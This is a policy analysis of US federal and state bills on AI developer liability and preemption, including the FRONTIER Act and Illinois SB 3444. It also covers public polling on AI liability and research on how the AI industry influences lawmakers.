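Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. Unlike the moratorium, it would replace state laws with federal rules, including requirements for safety frameworks, incident reports and outside audits every six months. The draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development of" an AI model. Laws of "general applicability" and rules on what happens after a model's release would remain enforceable, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

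The woman's negligence suit would probably have survived too, because negligence law applies to everyone and the draft's ban on establishing or enforcing a "law or regulation" closely follows the wording in *Sprietsma*. The developer's best reply would be that she was complaining about a test it had skipped before release. The draft defines "development" to include evaluating a model and deciding whether it is safe to deploy, so the developer could argue that a verdict for her would in effect regulate development. The word "specifically" makes that argument weak, because negligence law is not specific to AI development.

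Laws written for AI are at greater risk of preemption. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI warns in *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* (2025) that experts disagree about what "generally applicable" means. His example is Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects singers' voices from copying by any technology, though legislators clearly had AI in mind. Rhode Island's strict liability bills would be even harder to classify. They applied only to AI, so they were not general, but they required payment for injuries without regulating how developers build models.

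Bullock later called the June draft's preemption "sweeping". *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* replies that the draft covers the development of AI *models*, meaning the trained numerical weights, and not the far more numerous products built on them. A chatbot company can usually satisfy a child-safety law with filters, age checks and parental controls, without retraining the model. This argument is persuasive for most state AI laws, but it is weaker when the only effective fix is in the training. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) argues that the core safety work happens there.

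Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* praised the draft's audits but reported that House Democrats opposed the bill and Republican leaders were skeptical, some because they thought the preemption too narrow. The sponsors then split the draft into smaller bills. They put the safety rules in the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which they introduced on July 23.

The *FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would preempt less state law than the June draft. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reporting. The sponsors' summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. The bill would leave in place general laws "that do not target artificial intelligence developers" and laws protecting minors. But its preemption section has no expiry date, while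 the June draft's would have lapsed after three years.

The bill does not mention tort claims against developers, but it preempts any "other requirement", and after *Riegel* a developer could argue that this includes duties under negligence law. The argument would be strongest if the woman claimed that the company should have warned the public about its model or hired an outside tester, since disclosure and auditing are two of the preempted subjects. It would be much weaker against her complaint about the skipped test. In both cases she could answer that negligence law is general and that her claim imposes nothing new. Adding a sentence that preserves common-law claims, like the one in SB 315, would remove most of the doubt.

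The FRONTIER Act contains a liability shield for auditors. A licensed verifier would be "immune from suit and liability under Federal and State law" for losses from a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, though victims could still sue the developer. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which the plaintiff must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in ordinary civil cases. An auditor could hardly insure against a disaster costing billions, so few firms might take the work without protection. However, the shield would cover recklessness as well as carelessness, which leaves the threat of losing its license as an auditor's main deterrent.

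According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. Then Democrats won both chambers. On November 19, Trahan published a summary of a rewritten bill with "floor preemption", under which federal law would set a minimum and stricter state laws would stand. She has not released the full text. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

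| Proposal | Negligence suits against developers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Could have barred many | Removed by the Senate, 99–1 |
| RISE Act, June 2025 | Bars those over errors in professional use, unless the developer was reckless | Not enacted; expires in January |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Unchanged | No court ruling on preemption |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Unclear when a third party breaks the law | Not enacted |
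| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Probably unchanged | Split into separate bills |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Probably unchanged | Not enacted; Trahan is rewriting it |

Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* describes a Senate alternative, a March 2026 draft by Republican Marsha Blackburn that would override state law only where it conflicts with the draft.

A federal floor would not necessarily stop states from limiting developers' liability. The July text gives victims no federal claim against a developer, so they would still depend on state tort law, which a state could still restrict. To prevent limits like those in SB 3444, Congress would have to prohibit them explicitly or create a federal right to sue.

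### Why back a state law that expires?

SB 3444 would have lapsed once overlapping federal requirements took effect. It seems strange at first that OpenAI would want this, because the company would have lost its liability shield just as it took on new federal duties. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, it would have faced compulsory audits and ordinary negligence liability.

The clause makes more sense if OpenAI mainly wanted a single set of rules. If the state law automatically gives way to federal law, the company doesn't have to obey two overlapping laws or spend years litigating which one applies. The clause also makes the bill easier to defend in Washington, because it is harder to accuse the company of trying to entrench state regulation.

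OpenAI might also have expected Congress to copy the shield. An industry already protected in a large state can ask federal legislators to preserve the existing balance, which sounds more modest than asking for immunity. If so, the Illinois law would have been useful to the company even if it lasted only two years. No public evidence shows that OpenAI planned this, and the clause is consistent with either motive.

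### Reverse federalism

OpenAI's strategy for the states, which it calls "reverse federalism", is for several large states to pass matching laws before Congress acts. Because a developer releases the same model everywhere, the states' shared requirements become a national standard in practice, which Congress can adopt later. California's SB 53, New York's rewritten RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 have largely followed this pattern, with similar definitions and similar requirements for safety frameworks and reports.

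Opponents of state regulation object even to state laws that match one another, as a dispute in Utah showed. Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, proposed a bill with the same computing threshold as California's law and similar duties to publish safety plans and report incidents. This was close to ideal for supporters of matching state laws. The White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the state Senate.

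The 2025 moratorium faced a similar objection because it would have removed state rules without supplying federal ones. OpenAI accepts binding state duties and asks only that they match. This is a real concession, although the company prefers a federal law and its president has funded a super PAC that campaigns against state regulation.

Reverse federalism has a weakness for OpenAI because any state can go beyond the common standard. New York shortened the deadline for incident reports, and Illinois then added audits. A developer that wants one set of practices nationwide has to follow the strictest state on each point, so the standard tends to rise. Only Congress can limit how far states go, which helps explain why OpenAI kept asking for federal law while it endorsed SB 315.

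The method also works better for safety plans than for lawsuits. A company can write one framework that complies with three states' laws, but it can't make fifty court systems agree on whether a chatbot is a product. Matching liability statutes could change that. If SB 3444 had passed and other states had copied it, a liability shield could have spread as the transparency laws did. Those laws, by contrast, preserve existing claims.

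### The fight over a patchwork

State officials of both parties have opposed broad preemption. Forty attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose the 2025 moratorium, arguing that it would leave residents with no protection. After the executive order, the attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia objected to federal preemption, and Colorado's threatened to sue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In June 2026, 203 legislators from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter opposing the Great American AI Act. They predicted that the industry would "weaponize" the act's preemption clause in court to strike down state laws.

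The letter's prediction is plausible even if the preemption clause is narrow. A developer sued under a state AI law has little to lose by arguing preemption, and a small state may drop the case rather than spend years on appeals. Developers could use the same argument against injured people who sue them, and those people usually have less money than a state.

Few of these officials want to exclude Congress. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reported that the National Governors Association agreed in November that the federal government should handle national and international risks, while states govern how people use AI in areas they already oversee. At a debate in December, Fiefia similarly said that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks and that states should handle children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. But he rejected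 a three-year freeze, because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, replied at the same debate that companies need a "harmonized national approach". He pointed out that some state online-safety laws require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they would need to do it. This is a problem, especially for small companies, which may leave a state. EPIC's Alan Butler answered that Congress could match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct contradictions under ordinary preemption rules.

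CCIA's economist also estimated that preemption would gain the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption, so it is poor evidence of what fifty regimes would cost a developer. CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Those figures cover AI legislation of every kind, while the FRONTIER Act's sponsors name three state laws as targets.

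None of this is a strong reason to preempt negligence claims. Carmakers and drug companies have long sold the same products under fifty versions of tort law. Supporters of preemption also rely on tort law in their arguments. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that AI is "far from the Wild West" because general laws and the common law already deal with many of its harms. That is a respectable case for fewer AI statutes, but it works only if Congress still lets injured people sue.

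## Polls and press coverage: what they show about public influence

Nearly every poll on the question has found that most Americans want AI companies to be liable for at least some of the harm their products do. It is much harder to show that this opinion has influenced legislators. Few voters rank AI among the issues they care about most, and no known poll has covered the choice SB 3444 presented, between liability for carelessness and liability only for recklessness.

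### The Illinois poll

Opponents of SB 3444 cited the Secure AI Project's finding that 90 percent of people in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The group does not appear to have published the question, the sample size or the dates. In the *Wired* article, as Miller reprinted it, Scott Wisor only paraphrases the question, saying the group asked people "whether they think AI companies should be exempt from liability".

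If the real question was that short, it described a much broader exemption than the bill did. SB 3444 covered only certain catastrophes and did not protect reckless companies. A closer question would have been whether a company that published a safety plan and followed it should have to pay if its carelessness helped someone kill 100 people. Most respondents would probably still have said yes, since national polls point the same way, but the share might not have been 90 percent. (It could also have been higher, because the question would have mentioned the deaths.)

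### National polls on liability

Most of the groups that have polled Americans on this subject want AI companies to face more liability or regulation. Two of the surveys come from the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that opposes federal preemption of state AI laws. *Americans Want A.I. Safeguards By a 9-to-1 Margin* reports a YouGov survey, and Toscano and Stone's *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a larger survey with extra respondents in five Republican states and Michigan. *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) comes from Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group. *We need to be able to sue AI companies* is an opinion article in The Argument, an online magazine that ran its own poll. *AI Toplines* (2026) comes from the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for government oversight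 of AI.

| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Family Studies, September 2025 | 2,000 adults | Should families have "the right to sue an AI company" whose products contributed to harms such as a child's suicide? | 90 percent agree |
| Demand Progress, September 2025 | 2,000 adults | Should people harmed by faulty AI recommendations be able to hold developers or deployers liable, or should Congress protect AI companies from liability for unintended harm? | 59 percent for liability, 20 percent for protection |
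| The Argument, 2025 | Voters; number not given | Should companies be liable for a chatbot's advice if following it leads to harm? | 79 percent "definitely" or "probably" |
| Toscano and Stone, published January 2026 | Almost 6,200 people | Should companies face "major financial fines or penalties" in five scenarios? | 43 to 70 percent yes |
| AIPI, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Should there be no new rules, with users responsible for illegal acts, or compulsory guardrails for developers? | 8 percent for no rules, 78 percent for guardrails |

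The 31-point gap between the first two results probably comes mostly from differences in the questions. The Institute for Family Studies asked people to agree or disagree with a single statement about suffering children, a format that encourages agreement. Demand Progress offered an alternative and let people say they were unsure, which 21 percent did.

Demand Progress's poll also came closest to SB 3444, because its example of unintended harm was an AI service that helps someone build or use a biological or chemical weapon. This is about the least favorable example for liability protection, yet one in five respondents still chose protection. But the two answers were not true opposites, because the answer in favor of liability described bad recommendations while the other described a weapon.

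AIPI's question combines liability with regulation, so it doesn't measure opinion on either one separately. The answers also depend on the alternative offered, as support for no new rules rose from 8 to 17 percent when AIPI replaced the guardrails option with a temporary ban on more powerful systems.

The scenarios in Toscano and Stone's survey are more informative. Seventy percent of respondents would penalize a company whose AI gave instructions to a terrorist, and the same share would penalize one whose AI talked a depressed teenager into suicide. Sixty-nine percent would penalize the company if an AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant. Support for a penalty was lower for a major error in a legal case (58 percent) and for wrong answers to a student (43 percent). The terrorist and power plant scenarios resemble the two routes to a "critical harm" in SB 3444, so most respondents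 wanted to penalize companies in the kinds of cases where the bill would have protected them. However, fines go to the state, and someone could favor them without wanting private lawsuits.

None of the questions in the table specified whether the company had been careful. A right to sue any company whose product "contributed" to a suicide is close to strict liability if read literally. Respondents probably did not read it that way, and many may have imagined a company that ignored warnings. The polls are therefore good evidence that people reject blanket immunity, but not of which fault standard they want.

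The polls also leave out possible drawbacks of liability, such as chatbots refusing to answer medical questions. The Argument's article mentions this risk, but the poll question, as the magazine reports it, does not.

Americans do not support every right to sue a technology company. Pew Research Center's *56% of Americans oppose the right to sue social media companies* (2021) found that only 41 percent wanted people to be able to sue the companies over what other users post. The result for the terrorist scenario suggests that the public sees a crime by a chatbot's user differently, perhaps because the chatbot writes the instructions itself.

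The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a university survey that used a stronger method, a panel of adults chosen by probability sampling. In June and July 2026, 68 percent of its 1,320 respondents thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8 percent thought it had done too much. Public support for regulation is therefore not just a product of advocates' polls. Annenberg did not ask about liability, so the advocates' results on that question have no similar check.

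Another university survey tested whether people still support regulation after hearing counterarguments. According to the University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation could harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favored five regulatory proposals. Even a careful briefing can influence the answers, however, and the questionnaire from the Program for Public Consultation (2025) introduced some proposals with a list of things AI programs had done wrong.

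### How wording changed the results on SB 1047

The 2024 fight over California's SB 1047 produced polls so different that they seem to describe separate bills.

The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed SB 1047, promoted a poll that found more opposition to the bill than support (Rosenblatt, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, 2024). A month later, a national YouGov survey for Economic Security Project Action, a group allied with one of the bill's sponsors, found overwhelming support (*Registered Voter Omnibus*, 2024). AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) had found solid support in July. AIPI then wrote a new questionnaire with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill, and published the results as *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it*.

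| Poll in 2024 | Sample | How the question described the bill | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July | 1,000 Californians | Safety tests, and liability for catastrophes if the developer did not take precautions; arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% |
| Rosenblatt, August | 1,005 likely California voters | A new agency, and fines for small start-ups; an argument against only | 28% | 46% |
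| Economic Security Project Action, September | 1,136 registered voters nationwide | Tests and reasonable safeguards against disasters; no argument against | 78% | 12% |
| AIPI with Ball, September | 1,018 likely California voters | Safety protocols, audits, a new board and suits by the attorney general; arguments from both sides | 62% | 25% |

Rosenblatt's question was the most misleading. Respondents first read that AI could create up to 11 million jobs in California, then that small start-ups could owe tens of millions of dollars if they did not carry out "orders from state bureaucrats", although the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Even with this wording, opponents of the bill did not reach a majority.

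The Economic Security question was also one-sided. It listed a collapse of the financial system, a power failure and biological weapons as possible disasters, and gave no reason to oppose the bill. The national sample probably explains little of the difference.

The survey that AIPI wrote with Ball deserves the most weight, since each side could object to wording that favored the other. Its result was close to that of AIPI's July poll, which suggests that AIPI's earlier wording had not distorted answers much. But support was fairly soft. When the pollsters named prominent people and organizations on each side, only 48 percent sided with the bill's supporters, while 33 percent sided with its critics.

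In July, AIPI also asked about parts of the bill separately, and 70 percent favored holding developers of large models liable for catastrophic harm. That is 11 points more than supported the whole bill, but this question did not include the opponents' arguments. A 2026 Massachusetts poll, which Anthropic paid for, found more support for a whole bill than for specific measures. GBH's *Most Mass voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026) reports that 75 percent supported a proposed AI bill, while support for nine specific measures averaged 56 percent, so a legislator could accurately cite either number.

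Groups that favor liability also write loaded questions. In the Tech Oversight Project's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2026), a survey about social media, the pollster told voters that Meta and Google had "buried research showing their products had damaging effects" before asking whether to hold the companies accountable.

Polls on preemption also seem to conflict. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) reports that voters trust states over the federal government to regulate AI by more than three to one. Annenberg found that 52 percent wanted the federal government to take the lead and 15 percent wanted the states to. Both findings can be right, because people may want national rules but doubt that Congress will write them. AIPI's June 2026 poll supports this explanation. Half its respondents would let states regulate AI until Congress passes a law, while 20 percent would simply let states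 set their own rules and 16 percent would not let them regulate at all.

### Agreeing with a bill and voting on it

A large majority in a poll puts little pressure on a legislator if few voters will remember the issue at the next election. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters conducted that May and June. Twenty-seven percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two top issues. A Fox News poll found that voters considered AI regulation urgent. The results are compatible, because someone can call regulation urgent when a pollster asks about it and still choose a candidate based on the cost of living.

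In AIPI's July 2024 poll, 47 percent of Californians said a legislator's support for SB 1047 would not affect their vote, 38 percent said it would make them more likely to vote for the legislator, and 16 percent said less likely. Legislators therefore risked little by voting for the bill or by weakening it. The following month, 69 percent wanted the bill to enforce safety standards before any harm occurred, while only 17 percent preferred Anthropic's proposal to hold companies liable after a catastrophe (AIPI, *Poll: Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047*). Senator Scott Wiener nonetheless moved the bill a long way toward Anthropic's position, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the amended bill.

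Some advocates have asked voters whether the issue would change their votes. The Tech Oversight Project (2026) polled the Massachusetts district of Representative Lori Trahan, who was negotiating a federal preemption bill. Fifty-eight percent of respondents said they would be less likely to support a candidate who weakened existing laws on catastrophic risk. Such answers usually overstate an issue's effect on votes, because the pollster has just drawn voters' attention to one issue out of many.

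In an experiment, Toscano and Stone randomly assigned each respondent a Democratic or Republican candidate with one position on AI, then asked whether that position would make the respondent more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Because the assignment was random, differences between the groups' answers come from the candidates' positions rather than from differences among the respondents. Candidates of both parties gained support when they backed liability for harm to children. Republican candidates in strongly Republican states lost support if they favored preemption.

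The authors call these "genuine causal estimates" but warn readers to treat reported changes in votes cautiously. The warning is important because the experiment shows only what caused people's answers, and no participant had to weigh AI against issues such as abortion or taxes.

Public opinion that matters little now could matter a great deal after a disaster. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, compares AI with abortion before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. Polls showed that ending *Roe* was unpopular but not how badly it would hurt Republicans, and opinion shifted sharply once it happened. By the same reasoning, a vote for SB 3444 that did a senator no political harm at first could have become damaging if an AI model later helped kill 100 people.

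### When business wins: Olson and Culpepper

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) how a small group can defeat a much larger one. Lobbying takes time and money, but everyone in the group benefits from the result, including people who did nothing. A self-interested person will therefore lobby only if her own share of the benefit is worth more than the time and money she spends.

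Suppose a liability shield saves each of five developers $20 million a year, and the $100 million cost falls evenly on a state's 12.5 million residents. Each developer will gladly pay a lobbyist $200,000 for that saving. Each resident loses $8, too little to justify spending an afternoon at a hearing. The imbalance is even worse when the shield covers catastrophes, because the future victims don't know that they will be harmed.

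Olson's theory predicts that developers will get a liability shield unless another group with a large stake organizes against it. Lawyers who represent injured people have such a stake because they earn fees from the suits a shield would block. Advocacy groups with paid staff can also do work that no individual resident would find worthwhile. A rival developer may join them if opposing the shield helps its reputation.

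In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Managers usually got the rules they wanted as long as voters ignored the subject, because politicians relied on the managers' expertise and had little to gain by opposing them. As public attention rises, politicians can win votes by taking on business, so expertise and lobbying count for less. His theory predicts that a liability shield will have a better chance in an obscure subcommittee than after the national news covers it.

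SB 3444 fits both theories, so it is a poor test of either. National coverage, Anthropic's opposition and the governor's objection all came within about a week. Two California bills are better tests. SB 813's liability protection failed at a committee hearing that got little press coverage, after lawyers and consumer groups objected, as Olson's theory would predict. SB 1047 received far more attention than most state bills, and the industry still got the veto it wanted. That counts against a simple version of Culpepper's theory, although he could answer that attention from reporters and technology executives differs from attention from voters.

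Culpepper's theory better explains what happened after OpenAI gave up the Illinois shield, because quiet politics can still shape the details of a well-publicized bill. Negotiators dropped SB 3261's ban on deploying unreasonably dangerous models. This was a major loss for safety advocates, but hardly anyone outside the talks noticed.

### Research on how AI companies influence policy

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to benefit itself at the public's expense. Fifteen described agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems officials work on. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, and seven influence over the media. Interviews can reveal methods that leave no public record, but the impressions of 17 people cannot show how often those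 methods succeed. The study also predates SB 3444 by more than a year.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for "information capture", in which companies gain control by overwhelming regulators with technical material. They collected comments that companies, groups and individuals had sent to federal agencies on 40 AI proposals or requests for information, and used a language model to extract the sources cited in 2,664 of them. They found little support for the idea that public comments alone produce information capture. In comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law.

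This finding is reassuring only about comments, and being cited does not mean that a comment had influence. Earlier research reviewed in the paper found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules. The analysis also excluded 10,452 short comments, about 80 percent of them from individuals, so it provides little evidence about ordinary citizens. State lobbying can also bypass the comment process entirely, as OpenAI's request for SB 3444 did.

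*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that public alarm can lead to regulatory capture. Legislators rushing to regulate a fast-moving technology need expertise, and the companies they want to regulate have most of it. SB 315 partly fits this account, since OpenAI and Anthropic both took part in the negotiations. But the Secure AI Project had its own experts there, and an audit rule that most of the industry's trade groups opposed stayed in the law.

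### How criticism reaches officials

Criticism of SB 3444 spread largely through reporters' requests for comment. OpenAI answered *Wired*'s request with a statement of support, and by the next day Tolomia had covered the story for business readers and Miller for people who follow the Illinois legislature. One of Miller's readers wrote that the article was "breaking through online".

The press then reported the doubts about the shield that Senator Bill Cunningham had expressed by email, and Munis presented the bill as a battle between OpenAI and Anthropic. A rivalry between two famous companies interests a national audience more easily than a dispute over recklessness and negligence.

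A commenter on Miller's post speculated that NRG Energy, an electricity company, had donated $2,500 to Cunningham as a reward for the bill. The newsletter's editor mocked the idea.

Industry groups also publicize polls through the press. Just before the final votes on SB 1047 in August 2024, the California Chamber of Commerce got Rosenblatt's poll into *Politico*'s California newsletter without publishing the full results. Garrison Lovely obtained them and published the question in The American Prospect. Wiener called it a push poll, meaning a message disguised as a survey, about "a made-up bill no one is authoring". The Chamber replied that the wording came from the bill and posted the results later that day. The legislature passed the bill despite the poll.

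### What would show that coverage changed a result

Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule matching one group's wishes does not prove capture. Similarly, the failure of the Illinois shield matched what people told pollsters, but this does not prove public influence, because legislators could have rejected the shield for other reasons.

The timing of a politician's statement is weaker evidence of public influence than it looks, because press attention affects when politicians speak even if they have already made up their minds. Cunningham's email became public five days after the *Wired* article, but the public record could look the same if he had decided in February to trade away the liability shield.

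Dated private documents would be better evidence of whether press coverage led to the shield's removal. If they showed that Cunningham and OpenAI were still trying to save the shield on April 8 and gave it up the following week, coverage would be a likely cause. A March draft without the shield would rule coverage out. In New York, the date of Governor Kathy Hochul's redline similarly ruled out the first super PAC advertisement as the main cause of her rewrite.

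Researchers could also check whether officials and companies changed the parts of a bill that reporters criticized and left alone the parts reporters ignored. OpenAI disowned the liability shield, which nearly every article attacked, but not the clauses on European and federal rules, which several articles left out. This is modest evidence that coverage influenced the company.

Comparing many bills would help show whether press coverage affects their fate, but reporters prefer to cover extreme or contested bills, which would fail more often even if no legislator read the news. A fairer comparison would use differences in coverage that have nothing to do with the bill, such as when a hearing went uncovered because a storm or an election filled the news that day.

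There are no known polls of Illinois voters from both before and after April 9, which could have measured whether the story reached the public. Cunningham and OpenAI may have been responding less to voters than to reporters, a rival company and the governor's office.
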